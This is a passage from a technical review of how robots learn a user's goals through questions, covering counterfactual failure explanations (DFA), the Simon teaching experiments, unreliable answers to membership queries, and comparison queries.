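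Fang and colleagues made a similar edit in simulation by removing the object that the policies had learned to pick up in each scene. On average, the three policies then touched the object named in the new instruction in 64.4 percent of trials, up from 39 percent, and completed the task in 40 percent, up from 20. A search like DFA's might well suggest removing the competing object. The user's answer would then help the robot ignore that object, but it wouldn't show that the robot had been ignoring the instruction.

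Another way to learn about features the policy ignores is to ask a person what success looks like. *CoinRun* (2023), which revisits the coin problem, suggests that the agent could show someone different winning conditions and let them choose the right one. If the agent could not tell "get the coin" from "go to the right", one choice would settle it. A robot could do the same with variants of a goal example, because it can change the mug's color even if its policy ignores color.

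DFA's test could also run in reverse. The robot would change a feature, check that its policy still acted the same way, and ask the user whether its actions should have changed. This would reveal features the policy wrongly ignores. But a policy may rightly ignore hundreds of features, and the robot would have to ask about many of them to find the one mistake, so it would need the methods for choosing and grouping questions that DFA makes unnecessary.

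### Three simulated tasks

Peng and colleagues tested DFA in three simulated environments:

- In **2D Navigation**, an agent crosses a small map to a colored goal, sometimes with a distracting object nearby. Objects come in four colors.
- In **Minigrid**, an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and goes through it to a goal. The key, door, goal and any distractor can differ in color.
- In **VIMA**, a robot arm picks up one object and places it on another. This is the environment with 29 shapes and 81 colors.

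For each of the first two, they trained the policy on ten demonstrations. They then altered an object's color or shape, added a distractor, or made a change that the concept vector didn't cover, such as moving the goal to another corner.

The first two kinds of test each had two versions, one in which the changed feature was irrelevant to the task and one in which it was relevant. If the goal's color had changed, for example, the task might be "go to any goal" or "go to the yellow goal". Changes outside the concept vector always counted as relevant, and DFA had no valid counterfactual to show for them.

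### The pilot with five people

Before the main study, the researchers tested whether people could choose the right concepts without DFA. Five people each saw five random VIMA tasks, and none did better than chance.

Two participants chose too many concepts. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", only the shapes of the two objects mattered, but they also chose the objects' colors because they weren't sure how the concepts would affect the robot. The other three chose too few. For "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they chose the target's color but overlooked its shape. They saw a pan and didn't consider that the target could have been another object.

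The second mistake is the stronger reason to show variants, because a picture of a blue bowl in the pan's place would remind the user that the shape can change. But five people are too few to estimate how often such mistakes occur.

The pilot also mixed two questions. The researchers introduced it as a test of whether people could identify why a policy had failed, but scored people on whether they chose the concepts relevant to the task. In the flower task, an unfamiliar flower color could cause the failure even though color is irrelevant to the task, so a person could answer either question correctly and get the other wrong.

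### Diagnosing failures with and without a counterfactual

The main study had 20 participants, each with 12 tasks: three in 2D Navigation, three in Minigrid and six in VIMA. This produced 240 responses.

In the baseline condition, participants watched the robot fail, chose the concepts they thought had caused the failure, and said whether those concepts should matter for the stated task. In the other condition, they also saw a counterfactual in which the robot succeeded in an edited scene. In all three environments, participants were significantly more accurate at identifying the changed concept when they saw the counterfactual (p < .001 in each). The advantage was largest in VIMA, which had by far the most shapes and colors to choose from.

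The comparison was easier than it would be in a home because an oracle, rather than the participants, supplied the demonstrations DFA needed for its search. DFA therefore never had to work from a shaky or roundabout demonstration. The researchers note that a deployed robot would have to get the demonstration from its user.

It is also unclear whether the same people took part in both conditions. Peng and colleagues call the study "between-subject", which normally means that each condition has different participants. But they describe showing participants the failure alone, then showing them a counterfactual and repeating the questions. If all 20 people had answered both times, there would be 480 responses, unless the researchers counted each pair as one.

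If everyone saw the conditions in that order, the second answers benefited from extra time and a second look at the problem. A control group that watched the same failure twice would have shown how much this helped. The researchers also used a chi-squared test, which treats responses as independent, although each participant contributed several.

The counterfactual still probably accounts for much of the improvement, because it let participants diagnose the failure by comparing two scenes that differed in the feature they had to name. When the change was outside the concept vector, the correct answer was "none", and the absence of a counterfactual was a strong clue to that answer.

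Earlier work with Atari games also found that edited scenes help people understand an agent. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, changed a frame as little as they could to make the agent choose a different action. People without machine-learning expertise identified a flawed agent better with these images than with similar frames from the real game or with no explanation. Peng and colleagues consider an earlier version of that work the closest to their own. DFA extends the idea from one action to a whole demonstration and asks the user what the robot should do about the result.

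For a working robot, though, the accuracy of the diagnosis may not be the most important measure. DFA can already show the user which concept it edited, but it can't determine whether that concept should matter.

### When the changed feature did matter

The study tested this with tasks whose wording made the changed feature relevant. If the task was to go to the blue object, DFA might show that the robot would have succeeded with a red one. In 79 percent of cases, participants correctly said that the red object was not valid for the task. Their answers differed significantly between these tasks and the matching ones where the feature was irrelevant (p < .001), so they were not approving every edit.

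The other 21 percent of answers could seriously harm the robot's training. If a user wrongly says that color is irrelevant, DFA copies the demonstration in every other color and trains the robot on the copies. With VIMA's 81 colors, the robot would train on one correct demonstration and 80 that teach it to ignore the color it was supposed to look for. Asking only one question saves the user time, but leaves no other answer that could reveal the mistake.

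Peng and colleagues assigned the participants' preferences and stated the relevant ones in the task, so a participant could learn that blue mattered by reading "go to the blue object". The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people have preferences that a task description leaves out, although the researchers interpret the result as evidence that they do. The owner of a glass mug would have no such instruction to read. They might have a firmer view because the mug is theirs, or they might never have considered whether glass makes it a cup.

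### Fine-tuning with simulated answers

The researchers then tested whether better answers led to better policies. They used only tasks where the changed feature was irrelevant, and evaluated each fine-tuned policy on ten tasks. They compared four ways of choosing what to vary in the copied demonstrations:

- random changes to all possible concepts, with no human feedback
- the correct concept as often as baseline participants had identified it, and random changes otherwise
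- the correct concept as often as participants with counterfactuals had identified it, and random changes otherwise
- the correct concept every time

Policies improved as the feedback became more accurate. The random condition is a useful control, like the random teacher in Bender and colleagues' image-classification experiments. Both test whether a model improves because of the feedback or just because it has more data.

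But the fine-tuning runs used each group's accuracy rate instead of each person's actual answers, and this largely determined the order of the results. Suppose a policy succeeds 80 percent of the time after training on copies that vary the correct concept, and 40 percent after training on copies with random changes. A group that is right 90 percent of the time would average 76 percent success, while a group that is right half the time would average 60 percent. As long as varying the correct concept works better than random changes, the more accurate group will score higher.

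The results therefore show that identifying an irrelevant feature is useful. They don't show how a robot would perform after a conversation with a particular user, whose answers might be consistently wrong about one kind of feature. They also don't measure the harm from wrongly varying a relevant feature, because the comparison left those tasks out.

### The authors' limits and later work

Peng and colleagues name three main limitations. The robot needs a list of concepts and an editor that can change them, the search tries every possible value, and the user can allow either one value of a concept or all of them.

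The list of concepts didn't have to be complete, but DFA can diagnose only failures that involve a listed concept. ALGAE, developed a year later by some of the same researchers, reduces the need for a list by having a language model propose missing features. Peng and colleagues note that ALGAE works only when the behavior the language model predicts matches the desired behavior, and they suggest testing with a real person in future work.

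To shorten the search, DFA checked whether an object's presence affected the policy before trying different shapes and colors. It also had privileged access to the ordering of the objects, which a robot in a home would not have. Peng and colleagues suggest replacing the exhaustive search with gradient descent, which improves an edit through small numerical adjustments. Goyal and colleagues had tried this on pictures of birds, and it found the same edits as exhaustive search in about 80 percent of cases. Peng and colleagues also suggest learning from earlier tasks which concepts tend to cause failures.

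*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) trained a second policy to find changes that make a robot fail. The policy searches a mathematical space in which scenes with similar outcomes lie close together, so it can estimate the effect of a change without running the robot each time. It found up to 23 percent more distinct weaknesses than methods based on vision-language models. DFA could use the same kind of space, but it would need to search from a failure toward the nearest success.

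Other researchers look for weaknesses before the robot fails in front of a user. Majumdar and colleagues edited camera images to show changes such as a new background, then measured how unfamiliar the edited images were to the policy. Across twelve kinds of change and more than 500 trials on real robots, their predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. When they collected new data under the three conditions with the worst predictions, the robots succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions as before.

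D'urso and colleagues measure a policy's sensitivity without running the task. For each pair of original and altered images, they compute the *action drift*,

d = average over t of ‖N(aₜ′) − N(aₜ)‖,

where aₜ and aₜ′ are the actions the policy predicts from the original and altered images, and N puts the different parts of an action on a common scale. A large d means that the change has a strong effect on the policy. Fine-tuning on 20 to 30 short segments, chosen to cover different kinds of drift, worked substantially better than using the same number chosen at random. The researchers averaged over only three training runs and don't claim statistical significance.

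Their method assumes that none of the changes should affect the robot's actions. That is reasonable for shadows, but a user may well care about an object's color. The robot could instead rank features by action drift, ask the user DFA's question about the highest-ranked ones, and train itself to ignore only those the user calls irrelevant. It could do this before any failure and without a new demonstration. It would still miss features that the policy wrongly ignores, because their drift is close to zero.

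*RoboCoEvo* (2026) also edits scenes from failed attempts, but it preserves the kind of failure, whereas DFA searches for the edit that makes the failure disappear. An AI agent changes the positions of the robot and objects in a simulator, which gives the robot many versions of the same problem to practice on.

The restriction to one value or all values may be the easiest limitation to remove. DFA already makes a separate copy for each value, so it could leave out the colors a user rejects, though the user would have to answer more questions or mark a list.

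DFA's experiments were all simulated, and MIT EECS reported that the researchers hoped to test it on real robots and generate the new training data faster. Bobu, one of DFA's authors, later worked on ASQ, which requests new demonstrations of uncertain features. Merker and colleagues describe DFA as the closest earlier work, but say that it diagnoses gaps in the situations a policy was trained on, whereas ASQ diagnoses gaps in what people have taught about each feature. The glass mug fits DFA because the factory never showed the robot one. If people had shown it plenty of glass mugs without paying attention to how it carried them, ASQ would be the better match.

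## How reliably people answer

All the methods so far rely on people to judge a scene or answer a question about a feature correctly, but people sometimes get it wrong. In the DFA study, participants wrongly accepted about a fifth of the changes that mattered, even though the task's wording had told them what to look for. Some wrong answers are slips, which a robot can catch by asking again. Others come from people who haven't decided what they want, and asking them again only produces more guesses.

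### Teaching a robot what a house is

Of all physical robots, Simon has come closest to asking success questions, in an experiment by Cakmak and colleagues. The robot faced its teacher across a table that held 24 paper shapes, one for each combination of four colors, three outlines and two sizes. The teacher placed one shape above another and told Simon whether the pair was an example of a concept such as HOUSE. Each arrangement had six features, three for each piece. With 24 choices for the top piece and 23 for the bottom, there were 552 possible arrangements. Only 16 were houses, because a house needed one of the two pink triangles on top and one of the eight squares below.

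Simon essentially used the matching model to learn. After one correct house, 64 goals were still possible, ranging from one that required all six values shown to one that required none. Simon kept the goals that agreed with the most labels, so one wrong label couldn't permanently eliminate the right goal.

To ask a question, Simon chose an arrangement that divided the remaining goals as evenly as possible and asked the teacher to build it. It might say, "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" while looking toward the large circles and lighting its ears pink. The teacher could then make the swap and say whether the result was a house.

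This differs from an edited goal example in several ways. Simon started from whatever arrangement the teacher had just labeled, which might not have been a house. Replacing a small green square with a large pink circle changed three features at once, so a "no" didn't show which change caused it. Simon requested the swap, but the teacher made it, and Simon didn't ask in words whether the result would still count as a house. The researchers had told the teachers what a house was, so the experiment measured how well people convey a rule they already know rather than how well they judge variants of a goal they have never had to define.

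### Four ways of asking

Each of 24 people taught Simon four concepts, one in each of these modes:

- Simon never asked a question.
- Simon asked for a new arrangement after every label.
- Simon asked only if the last label had taught it nothing, or if it could already classify more than 80 percent of the arrangements.
- Simon asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

An experimenter checked the vision system's output and entered the spoken commands by hand, so recognition errors did not affect the results.

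Without questions, only six of the 24 teachers taught the concept exactly, meaning that Simon ended with a single possible goal and it was the right one. That is a low number for such a small problem. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, cite a result from the theory of teaching: if r of n features matter, an ideal teacher needs at most r + 2 examples, and never more than n + 1. Three features matter for a house, so five examples are enough:

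1. A small pink triangle above a large green square is a house.
2. A large pink triangle above a small yellow square is also a house, so neither size matters and nor does the color of the square.
3. A small green triangle above a large green square is not a house, so the triangle must be pink.
4. A small pink circle above a large green square is not a house, so the top piece must be a triangle.
5. A small pink triangle above a large green circle is not a house, so the bottom piece must be a square.

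By comparison, the standard guarantee for randomly chosen examples requires 96 of them for 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most 10 percent. People fall somewhere between these extremes. Cakmak (2012) reports in *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* that people who teach without guidance give suboptimal examples and stop before the teaching is complete.

Simon learned significantly more accurately and from fewer labeled examples when it asked questions, and more teachers taught the concept exactly. The three modes with questions did not differ significantly from one another.

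The passive mode always came first, however, so teachers had already practiced before Simon asked them anything. Some would probably have done better on their second attempt even without questions. Each mode also had its own concept, and teachers found some concepts more intuitive than others. The researchers varied the order of the three modes with questions, so comparisons among those three are fairer than comparisons with the passive mode.

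Practice probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, though. Six well-chosen questions can narrow 64 goals to one, so a teacher who answered them correctly would have taught the concept exactly without any strategy.

The questions did not save a significant amount of time. Teachers in the passive mode overestimated how much Simon had learned and stopped too early. When Simon asked questions, they underestimated its progress and kept teaching after it had learned the concept. They gave about as many uninformative examples as before. Cakmak and colleagues point out that the passive sessions would have taken longer if the teachers had continued until Simon had learned the concept.

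A robot could save time by telling the user when it has finished, but the user may not believe it. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010) describes an earlier pilot study in which one participant did everything Simon asked and taught it perfectly. He became "skeptical" when the questions stopped, and ran many tests to check what it knew. With a goal example, the robot could offer such a test by showing a few new scenes and stating which it would accept.

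### Questions that teachers declined

The researchers had told teachers that they could ignore Simon's requests. Teachers answered the largest share of the requests when Simon asked after every label, although the researchers had expected them to answer a larger share when Simon asked less often.

One likely reason is that many of the occasional questions were useless. Simon could request only one swap at a time. If its target arrangement differed from the current one in both pieces, it had to ask about an intermediate arrangement first, even if it could already classify that one. This happened more often late in a session, when few informative arrangements were left. Some teachers tested Simon on the intermediate arrangement, and it answered correctly. In the mode where Simon chose when to ask, most of the questions that teachers declined were about these intermediate arrangements. An image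 editor would avoid the problem because it can change both pieces at once.

Another reason, Cakmak and colleagues suggest, is that teachers who lead from the start may not want to give up control later. They asked teachers to rate control from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon did), with 4 meaning equal control. The average was 4.46 when Simon asked after every label, and teachers felt significantly less in control than in any other mode. Some said they had only a peripheral role. Another found the mode "really easy because I didn't have to think", which may be a warning sign, since a teacher who has stopped thinking about the goal is less likely to notice a mistake.

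Teachers still preferred a robot that asked questions to one that didn't, and rated it more intelligent. When they had to choose between the two modes with occasional questions, 16 preferred to give Simon permission to ask and eight preferred to let Simon decide when to ask.

People also have to recognize a question as a question. Simon spoke in the main study, but in the pilot it couldn't, so it asked by pointing at the piece it wanted to replace, looking at a group of shapes and lighting its ears in the color it wanted. Five of the seven people who saw these gestures misunderstood them, for example by taking red ears to mean that Simon was angry. Those five taught less accurately than the two people who saw no such gestures (71 percent compared with 80) and took longer (32 minutes compared with 25). The groups are far too small to prove that an unclear question is worse than none.

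A picture of a finished scene could cause a similar misunderstanding. If a robot shows its owner a picture with a green coaster and asks, "Is this OK?", the owner may take this as a proposal to replace the blue one and refuse, even though a green coaster would count as success. "Would this also have been fine?" is closer to what the robot needs to know.

### What people ask and what they find easy to answer

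In two later experiments, Cakmak and Thomaz compared types of question. They first had 12 people learn four tasks from videos, to see what humans ask in the robot's position. One task was making a pretend sandwich by stacking paper circles, and another was putting all the blue objects in a bin, as if sorting laundry. Participants could ask an experimenter anything except what the task was for. They had to ask at least three questions about each task, and asked about ten.

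Feature questions made up 82 percent of the total. Another 14 percent asked the experimenter to judge an action or a completed task, as a success question does, and 4 percent asked for a demonstration. The feature questions divided as follows:

| Form of feature question | Example for the coaster | Share of feature questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance test | "Does it have to be blue?" | 35% |
| Relevance test | "Does the color matter?" | 28% |
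| Value test | "Can it be green?" | 27% |
| Value request | "What colors can it be?" | 10% |

In 59 percent of the feature questions, people pointed, gestured, or picked something up as they spoke to show what they meant. One participant held up a green circle while asking whether the top layer had to be green. A robot could similarly show a picture of a green coaster and ask about coaster color in general.

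These percentages measure which questions people like to ask, which may differ from the questions they can answer accurately. Unlike most robots, human learners can also name a new feature as soon as they notice it and expect the other person to understand.

In the second experiment, 18 people taught Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour soda. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two scripted questions about it. For the cereal, it carried out a motion and asked whether the motion was acceptable, a success question about a motion instead of a finished scene. For the salt, it requested another demonstration from an unusual starting point. For the soda, it asked feature questions about the bottle's orientation and height.

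| | Success question about a motion | Request for a demonstration | Feature question |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ranked it smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| People who ranked it easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Average time to ask | 14.1 seconds | 7.4 seconds | 9.6 seconds |
| Average time to answer | 3.3 seconds | 24.1 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The preference for feature questions as the smartest was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the differences in ease were not (p = 0.21). Participants did not agree at all about which type was most informative for the robot. Each type of question was used with only one skill, so some of the differences may come from the skills themselves, which involved cereal, salt and soda.

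Feature questions took longer to answer mainly because a few participants didn't understand them and the experimenter had to step in. Without those cases, the average was 4.1 seconds, close to the average for success questions. Simon took up most of the time in success questions because it had to perform the whole motion first. A robot that asks about a finished scene only has to show a picture, so its success questions could be quicker than feature questions once the editor has produced the image.

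### When the answer is "it depends"

Of 18 people, 17 gave Simon a plain yes or no to the success questions and 15 did so for the feature questions. The questionnaires showed that some of these answers left out a condition. One participant said yes to a cereal-pouring motion and later wrote that it would work only with a full box. Another could not say whether Simon might pour soda from different heights, because "it depended".

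Success questions have this problem too, as the cereal answer shows. The user's answer was right for the one motion and one box they judged, but a robot that then ignored how full the box was would spill cereal or pour none.

Cakmak and Thomaz recommend building robots that can interpret "sometimes" and "possibly". The matching model can't represent such answers, because each feature in it either always matters or never does. If a user says the coaster can "sometimes" be green, the robot has to find out when. It could show a green coaster under a red mug and then under a white one. It could also ask the user to explain, which might reveal a feature it had overlooked.

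### A blur between a five and a seven

In all these experiments, the teacher usually knew the answer. The teacher usually didn't when Lang and Baum tried in 1992 to use membership queries to train a neural network to recognize handwritten digits. People had to label the handwriting, whereas a program could supply every label in the pair's earlier query learning experiments on artificial problems. Ordinary training got stuck on the larger of those problems even after 150 hours of computing.

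*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a failed attempt to have people answer an algorithm's questions. The algorithm typically asked about something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed. According to Angluin and colleagues, psychologists consider this normal, because people are generally inconsistent about exactly where a category ends.

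Searching for a boundary by bisection naturally produces such blurs. A digital image is a grid of brightness values, so a program can average images of a 5 and a 7 pixel by pixel and ask people to classify the result. Each further halving brings the search closer to the images people find hardest to classify.

The blur didn't look like anything a person would write, and it fell on the boundary between a five and another digit. A modern image model could fix the first problem by drawing a convincing pen stroke halfway between the two digits, but people would still disagree about what it was. ReQueST's experiments with digits avoided both problems because the users were simulated.

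The earlier search for how far a mug may move has the same weakness. Suppose a user would certainly accept the mug up to 21 centimeters from its place in the photograph, would certainly reject it beyond 26, and has no firm view in between. The robot tries 20 centimeters and gets a yes, then 30 and gets a no. It tries 25, and the user happens to say no. It tries 22.5, and the user happens to say yes. The last two questions fall between 22.5 and 25. After six questions the robot has located a boundary to within 0.625 centimeters, but four of the six answers were guesses, and the user would probably give different ones if asked again.

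A question can be informative for the robot and still easy for the user. At the start of a conversation, the robot can't tell whether the coaster must be blue, while the user may know immediately. Questions get harder later, when the robot has learned the easy parts of the goal and is unsure about the same things as the user.

### Allowing for bad answers near the boundary

One response is to stop expecting good answers near the boundary. In *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997) assume that a teacher may answer wrongly or say "don't care" about cases in that region, and that the learner will never have to classify such cases later. Under these assumptions, they extend an algorithm of Baum's to learn a region on the correct side of two flat boundaries, even when answers near them are wrong. One such region is the part of a table that is beyond a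 child's reach and clear of the stove.

The second assumption suits a robot that chooses where to put things. It can aim for 10 centimeters instead of 23, so it doesn't need to know what the user thinks about 23. But it can't avoid the region when it has to judge a scene someone else arranged, such as a mug a guest left half off its coaster.

Angluin and colleagues consider two kinds of imperfect teacher. One sometimes says "I don't know" but is otherwise right, and the other sometimes gives a wrong answer. Both give the same reply whenever a question is repeated, and the researchers assume that the questions that go wrong are the worst possible ones for the learner. When the teacher says "I don't know", for example about whether a blur is a 5, the learner may classify that case either way without penalty.

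The matching model fits the results of Angluin and colleagues well. Each feature is marked 1 if it keeps its value from the photograph and 0 if it changes. A goal is then a list of positions that must all contain a 1, which computer scientists call a monotone monomial. Angluin and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for learning such a rule from a teacher who answers yes, no or "I don't know".

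Wrong answers are much harder to handle. Suppose each of the four features in the mug scene has two possible values. One user wants exactly what the photograph shows. Another wants the same scene but doesn't care about the coaster's color. The two users disagree about only one of the 16 scenes, the one in which the coaster is green and everything else matches the photograph. If the second user misjudges that scene every time, their answers will be identical to the first user's, and the robot can't use success questions to tell the two goals apart.

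Mistakes are easier to detect when fewer features matter. If the user requires only that the mug be on the coaster, four of the 16 scenes can show that the coaster's color doesn't matter. If the user answers wrongly about one of the four, the answers about the other three can contradict that answer. The robot can look for such contradictions by testing a feature again with a different set of changes.

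To learn from teachers who give wrong answers, Angluin and colleagues also use equivalence queries, in which the learner presents its complete guess. They assume that the teacher answers these queries correctly, but a household robot couldn't assume that of the people it asks.

### Staying close to the photograph

Another response is to ask only about things that resemble real examples. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) develops this idea, which Awasthi and colleagues proposed earlier. A question is *q-local* if it differs from some real example in at most q features. Changing only the coaster's color in the photograph gives a 1-local question, and changing a group of four features gives a 4-local one. The paper expresses the hope that examples close to natural ones will look natural too. Its theorems describe what a learner could do with the answers and don't address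 whether people find the questions easier.

Questions that change one feature can reveal a lot. Suppose a user accepts a mug that is upright on its coaster or upside down on the drying rack. The robot starts with a photograph of the mug upright on its coaster. The user says no to moving it upright to the rack and no to turning it over on the coaster, but yes to changing its color. The robot can infer that an upright mug on the coaster is acceptable whatever its color.

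The robot has learned nothing about the drying rack, because getting there from the photographed state takes two changes at once. A second photograph, of the mug upside down on the rack, would let it learn the other half of the goal in the same way. The 2016 paper proves that this method works for rules with many alternatives, as long as the learner sees a clear example of each. It also proves that questions limited to any fixed number of changes cannot help with some other kinds of rule, such as those that depend on a few unknown features that can interact in any way. These negative results describe how the difficulty grows with the number of features, so they don't rule out success with a short list of features.

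Small edits keep the pictures from looking bizarre, but users may still have to judge cases they have never considered. The distance in a q-local question is the number of features changed, regardless of how hard the new values are to judge. A mug that overhangs its coaster by a centimeter differs from the photograph in one feature and looks ordinary, but its owner may not know whether to accept it. A mug on the floor also differs in one feature, and the owner will reject it without hesitation.

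A robot should therefore begin with clear changes. To test whether the coaster's color matters, orange is a better choice than a slightly greener blue. But an extreme value can provoke a "no" that a moderate one would not. An owner who dislikes neon orange may be happy with green, so after a "no" the robot should try another distinct color before concluding that the coaster must be blue.

### People who need to see more cases first

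Some people can't answer a question until they have seen others like it. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (2016), by Huang, Li and colleagues, gives the example of someone sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball. She has no trouble until she reaches a page about basketball jerseys. She leaves it and several similar pages undecided until she suddenly settles on a rule for all of them. In an earlier study by Kulesza and colleagues, people sorting pages by whether they were about travel made separate decisions of this kind about photography, rental cars and medical tourism.

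Huang and colleagues model this mathematically. The person (the "oracle") can label examples in some regions from the start but says "I don't know" about examples in others. Each new example from an undecided region gives her a probability β of an epiphany, after which she can label everything in that region. She therefore needs to see 1/β examples from the region on average. Repeating an example doesn't help, because the model counts only new ones.

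In the worst case, the wait adds a number of questions proportional to 1/β. Whether the learner needs these extra questions depends on where the undecided region lies. Huang and colleagues simulated a learner searching for a boundary at 0.5 on a line from 0 to 1. When the oracle was undecided about points between 0.4 and 0.6, the number of extra questions rose almost in proportion to 1/β. When it was undecided about points between 0.7 and 0.9, β made almost no difference, because the learner could find the boundary without any answers from that region.

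The same pattern appeared with handwritten digits, where the learner had to distinguish fives from everything else. When the simulated oracle was undecided about threes, which are easy to confuse with fives, a learner with a low β needed as many labels as one that couldn't choose its questions. When the oracle was undecided about ones, choosing questions always greatly reduced the number of labels needed. These tests involved no people, so they show what effect the delay would have but not how long people take to decide.

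An owner who has never thought about what else could go under a mug may not be able to say whether a folded napkin counts when the robot shows them one there. If each new example gives them a one-in-four chance of making up their mind, they will need four examples on average, and one owner in ten will still be undecided after eight. When the user could answer every question, eight questions were enough to find up to two relevant features among 16.

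After an "I don't know," the robot also has to choose its next question differently. The answer eliminates no goals, so the variant that divided them most evenly before still does, and a robot that follows only the halving rule would show the same napkin again. Instead, the robot should keep the same feature but change its value, for example to a cork mat or a saucer.

Showing several altered goal states together may be faster. Huang and colleagues suggest showing the person a screenful of examples without asking for a label on each, since Kulesza's participants sometimes reached a decision just by seeing more items. The robot could show the mug on a napkin, a cork mat, a saucer and a book, then ask which are acceptable. If the house has only coasters, the robot can skip the question, much as the simulated learner could ignore the region between 0.7 and 0.9.

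### Using "unsure"

A user who has to choose between yes and no may just guess. If the robot has 16 possible goals and asks about one feature, it will discard eight of them because of that guess. Allowing "unsure" as an answer lets the robot keep all 16 goals, though it uses up a question.

An answer of "unsure" can mean several things. The user may be unable to tell from the picture whether the coaster is cork or cardboard, in which case the robot needs a better picture. The answer may depend on something else in the scene, such as which mug is on the coaster. Or the user may not have decided, and more examples might help. The robot can ask which reason applies, though each follow-up lengthens the conversation. Some people may also choose "unsure" to avoid thinking about a question they could have answered.

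An "unsure" answer can also show that the robot's model of the goal is wrong. Angluin and colleagues describe earlier work by Frazier and others on a "consistently ignorant" teacher, who never says "I don't know" when the answer follows from their other answers. Suppose a user has accepted a green coaster and, separately, a white mug. Under the matching model, they must also accept a white mug on a green coaster. If they are unsure about that scene, the two colors may matter in combination, and the robot should test them together before treating both as irrelevant.

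### Repeated questions and changed minds

Asking the same question twice can catch a slip, but not a detail that the user overlooks both times. Users may also be less willing to answer the second time. Simon's teachers often declined to answer when they could tell that the robot already knew the answer, and a repeated question looks much the same to the user. A robot that says it wants to check an earlier answer gives the user a reason to reply.

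A different answer may also mean that the user has changed their mind. Huang and colleagues assume that an epiphany lasts forever, but acknowledge that real people may later doubt their earlier labels. They also note that earlier questions can influence later answers. For example, a user may find a green coaster more acceptable after seeing an orange one than if the robot had shown the green one first.

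Methods that tolerate errors are slow to respond when someone changes their mind, because they treat old and new answers alike. Suppose a user accepts three coasters that aren't blue, then decides the coaster should match the blue tablecloth and rejects a fourth. Simon's learner would keep the goal that allows any color, since it agrees with three of the four answers. The weighting method, with its factors of 0.9 and 0.1, would do the same. If the two goals started with equal weight, three acceptances would make "any color" 729 times as heavy as "blue only", and each rejection would divide that ratio by nine. The user would have to reject three coasters to make the weights equal again, and one more before the robot favored blue.

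The robot can avoid this by asking about the conflict: "You said yes to green earlier. Has that changed?" If the user says yes, the robot should discard the old answers about the coaster's color and keep those about the mug and its handle. If the user says the green coaster is still fine, the robot should ask what was wrong with the one they rejected, because it may differ in some way that isn't on the robot's list.

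## Other questions that reveal what matters

People give unreliable answers to success questions near the edge of what they would accept, often because they have never decided where that edge is. A robot could instead ask about the feature by name, show two outcomes and ask which is better, or ask what explains the user's choice. Researchers have tested all three kinds of question with real users. The answers contain different information, though, so a robot can't simply replace one question with another.

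### Four questions about one coaster

Suppose the robot has the photograph of the red mug on the blue coaster and wants to know about the coaster's color.

| Question | What the robot learns | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Would this still count?" (with a green coaster) | Whether this scene is acceptable | Judge one picture |
| "Does the coaster's color matter?" | Whether the robot can ignore color altogether | Imagine the other colors and understand the feature's name as the robot does |
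| "Which is better, this one or that one?" (blue and green) | Which scene the user ranks higher | Compare two pictures and choose, even if both are fine |
| "What made you choose that one?" | Which difference mattered most to the choice | Work out their own reason and express it in terms the robot can use |

An owner might prefer the blue coaster but happily use the green one. In the comparison, they would choose blue and give its color as the reason. A robot that heard only those two answers might conclude that the coaster has to be blue, and leave the mug on the bare table when it can find only a green one. A success question would prevent this mistake, but a robot that asked only success questions would have no reason to choose blue when both coasters were available.

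### Better and good enough

Researchers usually model a choice between outcomes A and B with the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(A chosen) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))),

where R is the user's reward function. Only the difference between R(A) and R(B) affects the result. Adding 5 to the reward of every scene would leave every probability unchanged.

Suppose the photograph has a reward of 10, the scene with the green coaster 8, and a mug on the bare table 2. One user accepts anything above 9, another anything above 5, and a third anything above 1. The first rejects the green coaster, and the third accepts the bare table. But all three would make the same choice between any two scenes, so the robot can't tell from comparisons which user it has.

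A success question locates the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable scenes, but it can't show how far a scene is from that boundary. The second user would accept the green coaster whether its reward was 8 or 5.1.

Comparisons can also show the relative importance of two features. The robot might show a mug with its handle to the right on a green coaster, and one with its handle to the left on a blue coaster. Each scene matches the photograph on one feature and differs on the other. If the user chooses the first, the handle's direction probably matters more to them than the coaster's color. If both scenes are acceptable, asking whether each one is a success would get two yeses and wouldn't show which feature matters more.

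In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) studied what a learner gains by asking both kinds of question. Their example is a recommendation system that can ask whether someone liked a restaurant, or which of two restaurants they liked more. Suppose the mug has to stay on one side of a straight line across the table, and the robot has n photographs of mugs in different places. With success questions alone, it may have to ask about nearly all of them. If it can also ask which of two positions is closer to the line, the number of questions it needs grows only with log n.

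Their method asks whether each of 30 random positions is acceptable, then uses up to 30 comparisons to find the accepted and rejected positions closest to the line. From these it can infer the answers for many other positions, and it repeats the process on the rest. Because each round can take up to 60 questions, the method helps only with very large collections. In three or more dimensions, the advantage disappears in the worst case unless the examples meet extra conditions, such as a clear gap around the boundary.

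A simpler combination is to sort all the options by comparison and then search for the cutoff with success questions. *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020) describes an earlier method that does this and notes that the learner doesn't need the complete order. With 32 colors of coaster, five success questions would be enough to find the cutoff in a sorted list, but sorting the list could take at least 118 comparisons, while asking about each color other than blue would take 31 success questions. Sorting first makes sense for a household robot only if it also needs the ranking.

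### Asking for the reason behind a choice

A single comparison provides at most one bit of information, and it can be ambiguous. If a user prefers a red mug on a blue coaster to a white mug on a green coaster, the robot can't tell whether they were responding to the color of the mug or the coaster.

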